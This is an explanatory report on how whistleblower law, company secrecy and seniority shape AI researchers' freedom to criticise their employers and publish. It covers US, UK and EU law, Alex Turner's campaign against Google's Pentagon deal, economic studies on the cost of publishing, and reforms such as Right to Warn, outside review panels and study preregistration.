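None of this would protect a researcher who went straight to the public. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, wants Congress to protect researchers who go public after other routes have failed.

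A related bill from October 2026 would protect people who disclose wrongdoing at workplaces under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction, according to *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (Office of Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky, 2026). The commission pursues companies that deceive consumers, so the law could protect a researcher who disclosed that their employer had made false claims about a chatbot's safety.

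### The United Kingdom

British law protects a wider range of warnings. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, as amended by the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, a worker may disclose information that she reasonably believes shows a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a danger to anyone's health or safety, damage to the environment, or deliberate concealment of any of these. She must also reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest. Danger to one person is enough, even if that person is outside Britain. The Act covers many agency workers and contractors as well as employees.

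The conditions get stricter the further a worker takes the information outside the company. A worker who tells the employer or a lawyer has the fewest conditions to meet. A worker who goes to a regulator on an official list must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and falls within that regulator's remit. Britain has no general AI regulator, so a researcher might have to present a danger as a matter for, say, the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law.

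To be protected when she goes public, a researcher must normally have already raised the matter with her employer or a listed regulator, or have good reason to fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence. She must not be acting for personal gain, and going public must be reasonable in the circumstances. The law relaxes some of these conditions for an "exceptionally serious" failure, but a tribunal would still consider whether she chose a sensible recipient.

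Dismissing a worker mainly for making a protected disclosure is automatically unfair, even in her first week, and the usual limit on compensation does not apply. A tribunal can also order the company to keep paying her until the hearing if she applies within seven days of her dismissal and her case looks likely to succeed.

Section 43J of the 1996 Act voids any agreement in so far as it would prevent a protected disclosure. Google DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticism therefore can't stop a former researcher from properly reporting a dangerous model. But Section 43J does not cancel the rest of the ban. A former employee who says that Google's military contracts are immoral is giving an opinion, and probably needs another defence.

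A researcher whom Google sued in England for breaking a clause against criticising the company might have some protection. To win more than a token sum, Google would normally have to prove that the criticism had cost it money. If it wanted an injunction to silence her, the Human Rights Act 1998 would require the court to pay particular regard to freedom of expression. English courts can also hold a company to a promise not to enforce a contract if somebody has relied on the promise and breaking it would be unfair. A researcher who spoke out after a Google executive said that the company would not enforce the clause could use that rule, but Google might be able to withdraw the assurance, with reasonable notice, for future criticism. The clause is probably weaker than it looks, but a researcher who tested it would risk a lawsuit with one of the world's richest companies.

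### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires member states to protect people who report breaches of certain EU laws. It covers employees, former employees, job applicants, contractors, shareholders and volunteers, as well as colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation because of the report. Whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe that what they report is true, and they may report inside the company or go directly to an authority.

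The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has applied the directive to breaches of its own rules since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the largest models, opened an online channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. Since August 2025 the makers of those models have had to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them if they don't. Breaches of these duties are the ones researchers at frontier labs are most likely to report. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed many rules on high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

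A whistleblower may go public if she has reported to an authority and nobody has acted properly within three months, or six in some cases. She may go public at once if she reasonably believes that the danger to the public is imminent or obvious, or that the authority would probably ignore the breach or expose her to retaliation. If her employer then treats her worse, it has to prove that its reasons had nothing to do with the report. National laws set the compensation. Contracts can't waive these rights. She is also not liable for revealing confidential information if she reasonably thought it necessary to expose the breach.

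The directive doesn't protect warnings about dangers that don't involve a breach of the laws it lists, and the AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. A researcher worried about an unreleased model might therefore have no breach to report. Protection also depends on where the researcher works. Someone in San Francisco can send a report to the AI Office, but California law governs her employment contract, and neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 clearly protects reports to a foreign authority.

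### Three acts by one researcher

Suppose a safety researcher at a large AI company in San Francisco tests whether models give dangerous advice. She manages nobody, is a covered employee under SB 53, and has signed a confidentiality agreement and a non-disparagement clause.

Suppose a researcher in California writes a paper showing that her company's chatbot recommends harmful doses of medicines more often than a rival's does. The company's reviewers reject it, and she posts it online anyway. No Californian whistleblower statute protects her, because she told the public rather than an authority and did not report a violation. The company can dismiss her and perhaps sue her. If the paper had shown a catastrophic risk, sending the draft to her manager could have been a protected report. In that case, the company could not lawfully have punished her for sending the draft, but it could still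 have punished her for posting the paper.

In London she would have a better case, since wrong doses endanger people's health and she had already raised the problem through the review. A tribunal would still ask whether posting the whole paper was reasonable, and the company might say she posted it to advance her career. In Dublin, under EU rules, she would have to connect the doses to a breach of the AI Act or another listed law, and meet one of the conditions for going public.

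Her position is much stronger if she goes to a regulator. Her tests show that a newly released model gives expert-level help with making a pathogen, but the company said in its published safety report that they found none. She sends her results to California's Attorney General. She can rely on SB 53 for reporting both the catastrophic risk and the false statement. A colleague on an unrelated product could report the false statement under section 1102.5. Her confidentiality agreement can't lawfully stop her, and the trade-secret exception should apply because she is reporting a suspected violation. The Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to $1 million from the company.

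She should still send only what she needs for the report. If she also copied the model's weights or thousands of unrelated files, the company could argue that it would have dismissed anyone for that. In Dublin she could take the results to the AI Office, since the model is already on the market. In London the law would readily protect a report to her employer, but she might struggle to find a listed regulator with the right remit.

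If a researcher writes on X, "My company is reckless," none of the whistleblower laws protects her, even though she reveals no secret. California's SB 53 doesn't cover public posts, and British tribunals require a disclosure to contain facts, not only a general accusation. In California the company could dismiss her for the post and might also enforce any non-disparagement clause she signed.

A few changes would improve her chances. If she and several colleagues wrote that the company was disciplining staff who took time to test models properly, the National Labor Relations Act might protect them. If she urged people to support an AI safety bill, she could argue that she was protected in California, which forbids employers to control their employees' political activities. If she added the pathogen results, a British tribunal would have the facts it requires, but she would be revealing confidential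 information and would still need to meet all the conditions for going public.

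## Do senior researchers have more freedom than junior ones?

Senior researchers seem to have more freedom in practice, although the law protects them little better than junior ones. The difference is hard to measure because companies don't publish figures on refusals or dismissals by rank.

In the table, "documented" means that an entry rests on a known case or a legal rule, although one case may not be typical. "Inferred" means that the entry probably follows from how companies hire, pay and manage researchers. "Unknown" means that the public evidence is inconclusive.

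| | Senior researcher | Junior researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Getting a paper approved | Documented: leading a team does not guarantee approval, as Gebru found at Google. | Unknown: no frontier lab publishes approval rates by rank. |
| Choosing projects | Documented: LeCun pursued his own theory at Meta for years, until the company's priorities changed. | Inferred: a manager assigns the work or has to agree to it. |
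| Obtaining computing power | Documented: Sutskever could argue for his team's share at OpenAI, but Tworek's requests failed. | Inferred: a pilot is possible, but a large experiment needs a senior sponsor. |
| Speaking in public | Documented: Hubinger endorsed Coxon's warning and is not known to have suffered for it. | Unknown: nobody can count the people who keep quiet. |
| Risk of dismissal | Documented: Google fired Mitchell, who led a team. | Inferred: the risk is higher, because the company can replace them more cheaply. |
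| Legal cover | Documented: supervisors have no federal right to protest jointly. | Documented: most employees who supervise nobody have that right. |
| Money at stake | Documented: the largest pay packages reach hundreds of millions of dollars. | Inferred: the sum is far smaller, but may be most of what they own. |
| Finding another post | Documented: LeCun left Meta and founded a company. | Inferred: it depends on papers, references and sometimes a visa. |

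Every entry in the senior column is based on a case or a rule, but only one in the junior column is. Famous scientists' disputes with their employers make the news more often than recent graduates' do. Many people also fit neither column, such as a safety researcher who is well known in the field but whom the company could replace.

### Why companies listen to scarce researchers

According to *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, an October Axios report (Curi, 2026), a small group of elite researchers has extraordinary influence inside OpenAI and other leading companies. Few people know how to improve the largest models, and in 2025 companies competing to hire them offered packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. These researchers also got favourable vesting schedules and a good deal of freedom to write on X, where they celebrate their own results, disparage rivals and argue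 about the risks of AI.

Researchers' bargaining power comes from the cost of losing them. Suppose that accepting a researcher's demand would cost a company $25 million. If it refuses, the researcher will leave with probability *p*, which would cost the company *L*. Giving in is cheaper if *p* × *L* is more than $25 million. If losing a star would cost $500 million, giving in is cheaper when she is more than 5% likely to leave. If the company can replace an engineer for $1 million, refusing her is cheaper even if she is certain to leave. More than 25 such engineers would have to leave together before refusing them all cost more than giving in.

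Companies have paid very large sums for such people. Noam Shazeer, who helped invent the Transformer, left Google and co-founded the chatbot company Character.AI. In 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology, in a deal that brought him back. Before he first left, Shazeer is thought to have written an anonymous memo calling Google bureaucratic, slow and averse to risk (Fortune, 2026). Google evidently did not hold this against him. The payment also covered the technology, so it doesn't show what Google would have paid for Shazeer alone. He left again in June 2026.

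Curi wrote that researchers also have some influence on politics. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Staff said they had also helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to supporting it, including a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, an independent auditing bill in California. An OpenAI investor told Axios that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers.

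The claims are plausible, but executives were also responding to a political backlash against AI and to closer scrutiny of safety incidents, as Curi acknowledged. OpenAI's spokesperson said that its policy positions ultimately depend on what it sees in its own technology. The cancelled donation is probably the best example of researchers' influence, because they had criticised that particular group. But the concession cost Brockman little, since he kept the money.

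Having rare skills protects researchers only if the company needs those skills. News that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni came out the day before Curi's report. The three were well known among people who work on AI safety, but OpenAI could probably train its next model without them.

### Alex Turner's campaign at Google

A military contract is a harder test of this bargaining power than a donation. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) describes how Turner, one of hundreds of research scientists at DeepMind, tried to stop Google's deal with the Pentagon by persuading one very senior colleague to oppose it. He began his campaign in January 2026, after federal immigration officers shot and killed two people in Minneapolis and he learned that Google sold cloud services to agencies in the officers' department. He soon extended it to the Pentagon, which was pressing AI companies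 to let it use their models for any lawful purpose.

Turner reasoned that Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers resigned, but would care about Jeff Dean, its chief scientist and thirtieth employee, who was helping to lead Gemini's development. Dean also seemed likely to sympathise. In 2018 he had signed a pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 he wrote on X that mass surveillance violates the US Constitution.

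When Turner contacted Dean that month, Dean suggested writing to the chief executives of Google, DeepMind and Google Cloud. None replied. Turner then organised a petition to Dean, and about 250 colleagues signed it within a day or two. Turner wanted Dean to know he would have support if he objected to a deal.

Dean's clearest public act was in March, when he joined more than 30 Google and OpenAI employees in a legal brief supporting Anthropic, a direct competitor of Google (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and Anthropic had sued. Turner says he had asked Dean to sign the brief. No other Google executive was as open about the dispute.

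The brief may have had some effect. According to a New York Times report that Turner quotes, the signatures added to some officials' worries that Google would withdraw from military work again, as it had in 2018. Turner, a fairly ordinary scientist, had recruited eight of the 18 signatories from DeepMind and could claim part of the credit, but Dean's name drew most of the attention.

Turner wanted Dean to go further and threaten to leave in order to stop the deal or secure binding limits. Turner spent his holidays writing a 25-page proposal for a committee to review military contracts. The chief scientist would appoint its seven members. Managers could overrule the committee, but an annual report to the company's AI staff would disclose when they had. Turner took the proposal to a lunch with Dean on 17 March and suggested that Dean lead the committee. Dean did not take up the idea, and Turner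 declines to describe the rest of their conversation.

He then sent the proposal directly to Demis Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. By Turner's account, they passed him to their subordinates and never gave him an assessment. Google signed the agreement in late April, and Turner resigned. Under the agreement, Google's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to legal experts, this wording did not oblige the Pentagon to comply.

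Turner believes that Dean never threatened to leave, because Turner would have expected a threat to produce at least some binding terms. The inference is weak. Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected his proposal, so Dean could have pressed Pichai hard in private and still lost. Dean may also have thought he could do more good by staying. Turner gives only his own side of the private conversations and warns that readers can't verify his characterisations.

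Other accounts support the public part of the story, but none confirms what Dean said to Pichai. Andreas Kirsch, another DeepMind research scientist, criticised the deal under his own name, and IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* takes its title from his reaction. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that about a thousand people eventually signed the letter against the deal, but that many colleagues still didn't know the deal existed. A former employee who had resigned over Project Maven said Google had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for staff to organise.

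Dean left Google in August 2026 to start a company with three other senior AI researchers. Turner added a note to his essay praising Dean for honouring the 2018 pledge, but admitting that no public information linked Dean's departure to the Pentagon. Dean himself said that Pichai had tried over several meetings to keep the group, but that they wanted the fun and freedom of a start-up. Google also agreed to invest in the new company, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), so the departure looks more like a friendly separation than a protest.

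Pichai's efforts to keep Dean show that Turner was right about how much Google valued him, but not that a threat would have stopped the deal. A refusal might have cost Google far more than a $25 million donation, since the Pentagon had just ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products. Several competitors had accepted similar terms, so Google's refusal would not have kept AI out of classified military systems.

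At least one senior employee resigned over OpenAI's own Pentagon deal, and some customers boycotted ChatGPT. Sam Altman then apologised for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic", and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. Dissent by researchers may achieve more when customers complain too.

The campaign also shows that researchers can be free to criticise a decision without being able to influence it. Turner posted criticism in an internal channel, messaged the chief executive and attacked the deal on X while still employed, and he describes no punishment for any of it. Google signed the deal even though senior managers had assured him that it wouldn't.

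### What makes senior researchers more careful

People often take a senior researcher's opinion for the company's. The signatories of the brief acted in their personal capacities, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Jeff Dean, Google Chief Scientist, and other AI researchers at Google* (2026), but the headline gave Dean's job title. Pentagon officials reportedly drew conclusions about Google from the employees' signatures. Customers may ignore a first-year researcher who posts that a model is unsafe, but if the chief scientist posts it, they may reasonably assume that the company has found a problem, and a disclaimer about personal views won't reassure them much.

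Senior researchers also know more secrets. A junior researcher may know the results of one safety test, while the head of research knows the release date, the cost of training and what the board has discussed, so almost any specific criticism she makes is likely to draw on confidential information. Even a general remark can reveal something. If she says progress in the field has slowed, competitors may guess that her company's latest training run went badly.

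Senior researchers also have reason to be cautious because they tend to own more of the company's shares. If a controversy lowers the share price by 1%, someone with $50 million in shares loses $500,000, compared with $5,000 for someone with $500,000 in shares. A famous scientist's criticism is also more likely to move the price. Companies can add to this financial pressure by offering retention bonuses when a dispute begins. Turner preferred to rely on Dean alone rather than a group of senior colleagues, partly because Pichai could break up a group by offering some members bonuses of, say, $15 million. Those who refused the money would not know how many others still meant to resign.

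Senior staff may also have to wait longer before joining a competitor, since DeepMind's non-competes reportedly lasted a year for some of them. The main US federal law protecting workers who protest together doesn't cover supervisors. A research lead has to consider her team too, because if she resigns, they lose the person best able to get them computing power. The Superalignment team lost that person when Sutskever stopped coming to work.

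Promotion can also give researchers power over what their colleagues work on and publish. A research director can refuse a colleague's project or paper. Dean, for example, defended Google's objections to Timnit Gebru's paper. Some of senior researchers' freedom is therefore power over junior ones, and a company could give its leaders more of this power without making its research any freer.

### Why junior researchers have more to lose

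A blocked paper does more damage to a researcher who has few others. Someone with four published papers who can't release another loses a fifth of what would have been her record, while a scientist with 200 would hardly notice. A delay can also hurt her if she is applying for a university post, because the hiring committee won't see in time a paper that comes out six months after she applies.

Work on an unpublished model is also hard to show to another employer. Technical reports on large models often list hundreds of contributors, so a reader can't tell who had the important idea. This matters less for Dean, whose work is already well known in the field. Publishing can make it easier for a junior researcher to change jobs. Sauermann and Roach (2011), in *Not All Scientists pay to be Scientists*, found that some young life scientists wanted to publish partly to move to better-paid jobs.

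A researcher without published papers depends more on references. Only a few companies train the largest models, and their managers often know one another from earlier jobs. A former manager who describes her as difficult in a private message could keep her from being hired without her ever finding out. She can ask a co-author at a university for a reference instead, but only if the company let her work with one.

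Immigration rules make dismissal worse for some foreign researchers. In the United States, a researcher on an H-1B visa, a common work visa for graduates, normally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor, change to another status or leave the country. Frontier labs can take longer than that to interview a candidate and make an offer. If her employer had sponsored her for permanent residence, she may have to repeat part of that process with a new employer.

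Well-known scientists can more easily qualify for permanent residence in the United States as people of extraordinary ability, and they can apply without an employer. In Britain, the Skilled Worker visa requires a sponsoring employer, but the Global Talent visa doesn't. Accomplished young researchers can sometimes qualify for the routes that don't require an employer too, but publications are among the usual evidence. A company that blocks their papers may therefore make it harder for them to stay in the country without its help.

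Junior researchers do have some advantages. They usually know fewer secrets, attract less attention and can speak to a reporter anonymously without the details immediately identifying them. In California, where non-compete agreements are unenforceable, a junior researcher with a good offer and no visa problem can start at a rival within weeks.

### How much pay scientists give up to publish

Economists studied the value of publishing to company scientists long before the AI boom. Scott Stern, whose 2004 article inspired much of this work, compared the job offers that each postdoctoral biologist received, because able scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom, which can hide how much pay they give up for that freedom. For example, if one biologist has offers of $150,000 with permission to publish and $180,000 without it, and a less sought-after colleague has a single offer of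 $100,000 without it, the job that allows publishing pays $150,000 and the others average $140,000. Publishing then seems to come with higher pay, even though the first biologist would have to give up $30,000 to publish.

Stern found that, for the same person, offers with more scientific freedom tended to pay less. The result disappeared if he ignored differences between the people who received the offers. *How much does it cost to be a scientist?* (2016) also shows how such differences can distort pay comparisons. The gap between academic and industrial pay narrowed from 28% to 13% after an adjustment for personal characteristics and for which scientists chose each career.

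Stern's method measures what employers offer, but not what each scientist would accept. *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (Sauermann and Roach, 2014) studied this by surveying more than 1,900 science and engineering doctoral candidates who were about to look for work. The candidates chose between hypothetical jobs with different pay and publishing rules. The median candidate wanted 18% more pay to accept a job that barred publication, but 24% wanted nothing extra, according to a summary in Harvard Business Review (2015). Among those most likely to go into industrial research, more than a third would have given up publishing without extra pay. Others would have refused to give it up for almost any salary.

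Candidates who rated their own ability highly, or who trained at leading institutions, wanted more money to stop publishing. They also expected higher pay in jobs that let them publish, so a company couldn't hire them cheaply just by offering that freedom. In *The Price of Silence*, based on an earlier survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, Sauermann and Roach pointed out that a secretive company could save money by hiring people who cared little about publishing, but might end up with less able scientists.

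Apple's experience fits this argument. In 2015 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, said that the strongest researchers didn't want to work somewhere closed and secret. Bloomberg's *Apple's Secrecy Hurts Its AI Software Development* (2015) reported that Trevor Darrell of the University of California, Berkeley, thought top students choosing a job cared most about being able to keep publishing. In December 2016 Apple's director of AI research announced that the company would begin to publish. SiliconANGLE's *Apple to start publishing its artificial intelligence research* (2016) reported that the aim was to attract and keep talented researchers.

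Applicants could put pressure on Apple because Google and Facebook offered more openness. Now that several frontier labs have tightened their rules, a new graduate has fewer open employers to choose from. Pay has also risen a lot. If the 18% figure still applied, a researcher on $300,000 would want another $54,000 to give up publishing, and a company that offers some people hundreds of millions could easily afford that. This may help explain why frontier labs have been able to restrict publication and still recruit.

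But the surveys are over a decade old, cover many sciences and are based on hypothetical jobs. A candidate who says she would give up publishing for an 18% raise may change her mind after three years without a paper.

Recent data on AI researchers cover their publications, not their pay. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026) summarises a study by Jurowetzki and colleagues of 143,000 AI researchers and 1.7 million papers from 2000 to 2021. They found that researchers who moved from universities to companies produced less cited and less novel work the longer they stayed in industry. Company secrecy may be one cause, but these researchers may also have put their best ideas into products. Either way, a researcher who spends ten years in industry could find it harder to return to a university, unless she is already famous.

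Coakley and colleagues suggested that the industry papers still reaching conferences may essentially be academic research by people with academic backgrounds. They did not compare senior and junior authors, so their data can't show which group's papers have disappeared.

### An example of what speaking out costs

Suppose a senior and a junior researcher at the same company are each deciding whether to publish the same criticism of it. The figures are invented. The senior researcher has $30 million in savings, $20 million in unvested equity and a 2% chance of being dismissed for publishing. Her expected loss is 0.02 × $20 million = $400,000, or about 1% of her savings. The junior researcher has $100,000 in savings, $600,000 in unvested equity and a 15% chance of being dismissed. His expected loss is 0.15 × $600,000 = $90,000, or 90% of his savings.

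Her expected loss is over four times his in dollars, but his is nearly 70 times as large relative to savings. Even if the company were certain to dismiss her, she would lose equity worth two-thirds of her savings, still a smaller share than his expected loss. After a dismissal, she would have $30 million to live on and to pay lawyers, while he would have $100,000.

Dismissal would cost him more relative to his savings, which explains part of the gap. Even if he faced the same 2% risk as she does, his expected loss would be $12,000, or 12% of his savings, which is nine times her share. The rest of the gap comes from his higher risk of dismissal. No one has measured the real risks, but speaking out would probably be harder for junior critics even if they were no more likely than senior ones to lose their jobs.

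A comparison with savings alone makes his position look somewhat worse than it is, because his unvested equity also has value to him. Economists often assume that people care about proportional changes in their total wealth, so losing half of $700,000 hurts as much as losing half of $50 million. On that assumption, she would pay about $510,000 to remove the risk, or 1% of her total wealth including unvested equity, while he would pay about $177,000, or 25% of his.

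Finding another job would change these figures. If a competitor replaced 90% of her lost equity to recruit her, her expected loss would fall to $40,000, less than half of his in dollars. If he held a work visa and found no new sponsor within 60 days, he could lose his right to stay in the country as well as his salary. He could lower his risk by signing a letter with hundreds of colleagues, but he would have to agree to wording that all of them could accept.

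## Are the restrictions justified, and what could replace them?

A company that could keep none of its research secret would probably do less research, because rivals can copy a published training method for almost nothing, even if it cost $50 million to develop. Free publication could also leave researchers knowing less about their own company's work. Anthropic already keeps some techniques from most of its staff, and a company whose employees could publish at will would have reason to hide much more from them.

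A company that pays for research has a good claim to its methods, but a weaker claim to hide evidence of harm, because other people bear the harm. Suppose a flaw in a chatbot will cost its users $100 million in losses they will never trace to it, and announcing the flaw would cost the company $10 million in sales. The company does better by keeping quiet, even though an announcement would save users ten times what the company would lose. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* gives asbestos as a real example. Asbestos companies were among the first to notice the damage to lungs, because their own employees fell ill, but no remedy would have preserved their profits, and they did not disclose the damage.

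The risk of helping attackers is a better reason for secrecy, because it applies no matter who paid for the work. A university cryptographer who found a weakness in the codes that protect the internet would have the same reason as Anthropic to withhold the method. But when a company's own staff decide what is dangerous, they can easily include findings that are only embarrassing. A rough test is to imagine the same paper about an unnamed model. If it would still help an attacker, the concern about misuse is real. If nobody would mind the anonymous version, the company is probably protecting its reputation. A method for extracting weapons instructions from a chatbot passes this test, but a finding that Gemini is weaker than GPT-4 does not. It matters a great deal who applies the test, because outsiders can't apply it to papers they never see.

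Companies can also argue that leaks make staff less candid with one another. Safety work depends on people writing frankly about failures, and they will write less if they expect to read their messages in a newspaper. Facebook's experience supports this. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a product manager, leaked internal research, including studies of Instagram's effect on teenagers' mental health. Many employees had been able to open such documents, and within weeks the company made some internal discussion groups private. The leak informed the public but probably made work harder for the researchers who stayed.

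An AI company could protect candour by keeping its staff's names and messages private, and still publish what went wrong. In a similar system, NASA has since 1976 collected confidential reports of mistakes from American pilots and air traffic controllers, removed the names and published the contents. The aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise a pilot for an unintentional violation reported within ten days.

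Another argument for the restrictions is that staff accepted them, and most staff are well paid and had other offers. This is a reasonable defence of an ordinary confidentiality agreement, since the company shared its secrets with the researcher because she had agreed to keep them. It is a poor defence of terms that staff discovered only when they left, as at OpenAI. And although an employee can give up her own right to speak, she can't consent on behalf of the people a dangerous model might hurt.

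### Which secrets are worth keeping

All of these grounds justify some secrecy, but for different kinds of finding. Reputation alone justifies none.

| Finding | What a company can reasonably withhold | What it should release |
|---|---|---|
| A cheaper way to train models | The method, until rivals discover it | Any effect on safety |
| A way to make a model help build a weapon | The working details, perhaps indefinitely | The existence and severity of the weakness |
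| A flaw in a product that people use | The steps for exploiting it, until the company has had time for a repair | The flaw and its effects |
| An effect on users' health or on jobs | Users' private data | The result, favourable or not |
| A failed safety test | Staff names, messages and dangerous test material | The result and what the company did about it |

The hardest cases fall into two categories at once. For example, a design that lets a model reason without words may be a valuable trade secret, which gives the company a good reason not to publish it. But the design also makes the model harder to monitor, so outsiders have a good reason to want to know about it. Showing it to a trustworthy outsider would satisfy both sides, and several of the proposed reforms are ways of doing that.

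### The Right to Warn principles

The current and former employees who signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in 2024 asked companies to accept four principles. First, companies would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with pay that people had already earned. Second, they would set up an anonymous way for staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. Third, they would let staff raise such concerns publicly, provided that staff protected trade secrets. Fourth, they would not retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed. The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff should use it first.

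Companies have adopted parts of this. OpenAI's release of its former staff and Anthropic's promise on safety criticism cover most of the first principle. Reports made through the anonymous channel that SB 53 requires go only to the company's own directors and officers. No frontier lab appears to have accepted the fourth principle, which would change the most. It would protect a researcher who told the board that a model had failed its safety tests and then saw the company release it anyway.

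The exceptions could remove much of this protection. Tomek Korbak was talking to METR, which is plainly an independent organisation with relevant expertise, and OpenAI still accused him of mishandling sensitive information. The fourth principle also does not define when a process has "failed". If a board considers a warning for two months and decides that the risk is acceptable, the employee and the company may disagree about whether the process failed. A company could avoid some of these arguments by naming the outside organisation in advance and setting a deadline for responding to warnings.

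The principles cover only concerns about risk, so they would have done little to help Satrajit Chatterjee, whose blocked paper at Google was about whether a method of designing chips worked.

### Publication rights in contracts

Medicine has dealt with a similar conflict. Betty Dong, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, found that a popular thyroid drug called Synthroid was no better than cheaper versions. She had signed a contract that let the drug's maker veto publication. In January 1995, shortly before her paper was due to appear in the medical journal JAMA, she withdrew it under legal pressure, and it did not appear until 1997.

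In September 2001 the editors of leading medical journals, including JAMA and The Lancet, jointly announced that they would not publish studies whose sponsors had sole control of the data or could withhold publication. Sponsors could still read and comment on papers before publication. The rule worked because drug companies needed the journals, which doctors read and trust. When Michelle Mello and colleagues surveyed 107 American medical schools a few years later, more than 85% said they would reject a contract that let a sponsor decide whether to publish, but half would let the sponsor write the first draft.

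The medical rule suits AI companies' grants and joint projects with universities. It is harder to apply to the companies' own staff, because the editors were protecting academics who did research for drug companies, not the drug companies' employees. AI conferences also have less leverage than medical journals, since frontier labs can do without them. Conferences could more easily require authors to disclose whether a company had reviewed the paper and what changes it had asked for. Readers of Google's softened paper on recommendation systems would have found that information useful.

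Meta's research on the 2020 American election was one of the technology industry's most serious attempts at such an arrangement. The outside academics took no money from Meta, had the final say over the text, and registered their analyses in advance. Meta could not block a paper because it disliked the findings. Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin professor who observed the project, judged the research rigorous but called the arrangement "independence by permission". Meta's staff handled the raw data and knew far better than the academics what the company could measure, so they strongly influenced which questions the team asked.

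### Deadlines and an outside appeal

A company could promise to review each paper within, say, 30 days and to release it unless a reviewer objected in writing on one of a few stated grounds. The author could appeal an objection to a small panel outside the company, whose members would read the paper in confidence.

American intelligence officers face a similar review before they publish. In 1972 a federal appeals court held that the CIA could require a former officer, Victor Marchetti, to submit his writing for review, but that it should answer within 30 days and that he could challenge a refusal in court. In practice, writers have often waited many months for the agency to review their books, and judges usually defer to it. A deadline therefore helps most if the paper is published automatically when the time runs out.

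An outside panel can also judge whether dangerous research should be published. In December 2011 an American government advisory board on biosecurity, which had no product to protect, recommended that two teams leave out key details of how they had made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets. The following March, after reading revised versions, the board supported publishing both papers in full. The vote was unanimous for one and 12 to 6 for the other, which shows that specialists can disagree about such cases.

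No frontier lab is known to let researchers appeal publication decisions to someone outside the company. If one did, the main benefit would be that reviewers had to give written reasons that outsiders might read. A reviewer who wanted to block an embarrassing paper could still ask for another experiment and restart the review period, as academic reviewers do. Researchers might also hesitate to appeal against a director who influences their next promotion. The company could reduce both problems by publishing how many papers it reviews, delays and refuses each year, which would take very little work.

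It would also be hard to staff a panel with independent experts, because most people who understand frontier models well enough to judge a trade secret work for a frontier lab, have worked for one, or want to.

### Registering studies in advance

When researchers register a study, they record their question, method and planned measurements in a dated register before they see the results. If the company then holds the study back, outsiders can see an entry without a paper. They could begin to estimate how far selective publication has distorted the published evidence.

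From July 2005 the same group of medical editors refused to publish trials that researchers had not registered at the start, and American law has required registration of most drug trials since 2007. Registration seems to have made a large difference. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin looked at large heart-disease trials funded by the US government. Of the 30 published before 2000, when registration became usual, 17 (57%) reported a benefit on the main measure, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published afterwards. Registration may not explain the whole drop, since other standards rose as well, but it stopped researchers from quietly choosing a more flattering measure at the end.

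Compliance has been worse. In 2020 Nicholas DeVito and colleagues checked 4,209 clinical trials whose results were legally due on the American register. About 41% had reported on time, and 64% had reported by the time of the check. A register shows which results are missing, but someone still has to make sponsors supply them.

AI researchers have tried registering studies in advance. At a NeurIPS workshop in 2020, reviewers accepted proposals before the researchers had run the experiments. Registration suits planned studies, such as those of whether a chatbot makes lonely users lonelier or how many jobs a model displaces. If OpenAI's economists had registered their projects, outsiders could now check the claim that the company became reluctant to publish bad news. Exploratory work is harder to register, because a researcher exploring the inside of a model doesn't know what she will find.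 An entry might also reveal an unreleased product, although the register could keep that entry sealed until the release.

Companies could still get around the rule. As *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* points out, a technology company can try out different study designs in private. It could then register only the one it already expects to give a favourable result.

### University posts and visiting economists

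A researcher with a university post as well as a company job, like Yann LeCun while he was at Meta, still has a job after falling out with the company. But the university post doesn't cancel a confidentiality agreement, and it may not make the researcher feel free to speak. Geoffrey Hinton divided his time between Google and the University of Toronto for a decade, and he left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. Such joint posts are also mostly open to people who are already well known.

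OpenAI is trying a variant with economists. Three part-time economists in residence, from Northwestern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the Wharton School, lead their own work while on its team. Three doctoral students from MIT, Berkeley and Harvard are visiting researchers. The company also supports 14 projects by outside academics, including one by Anders Humlum of the University of Chicago. He had already found, with Emilie Vestergaard, that chatbots had barely changed Danish workers' pay or hours, so OpenAI has not picked only enthusiasts.

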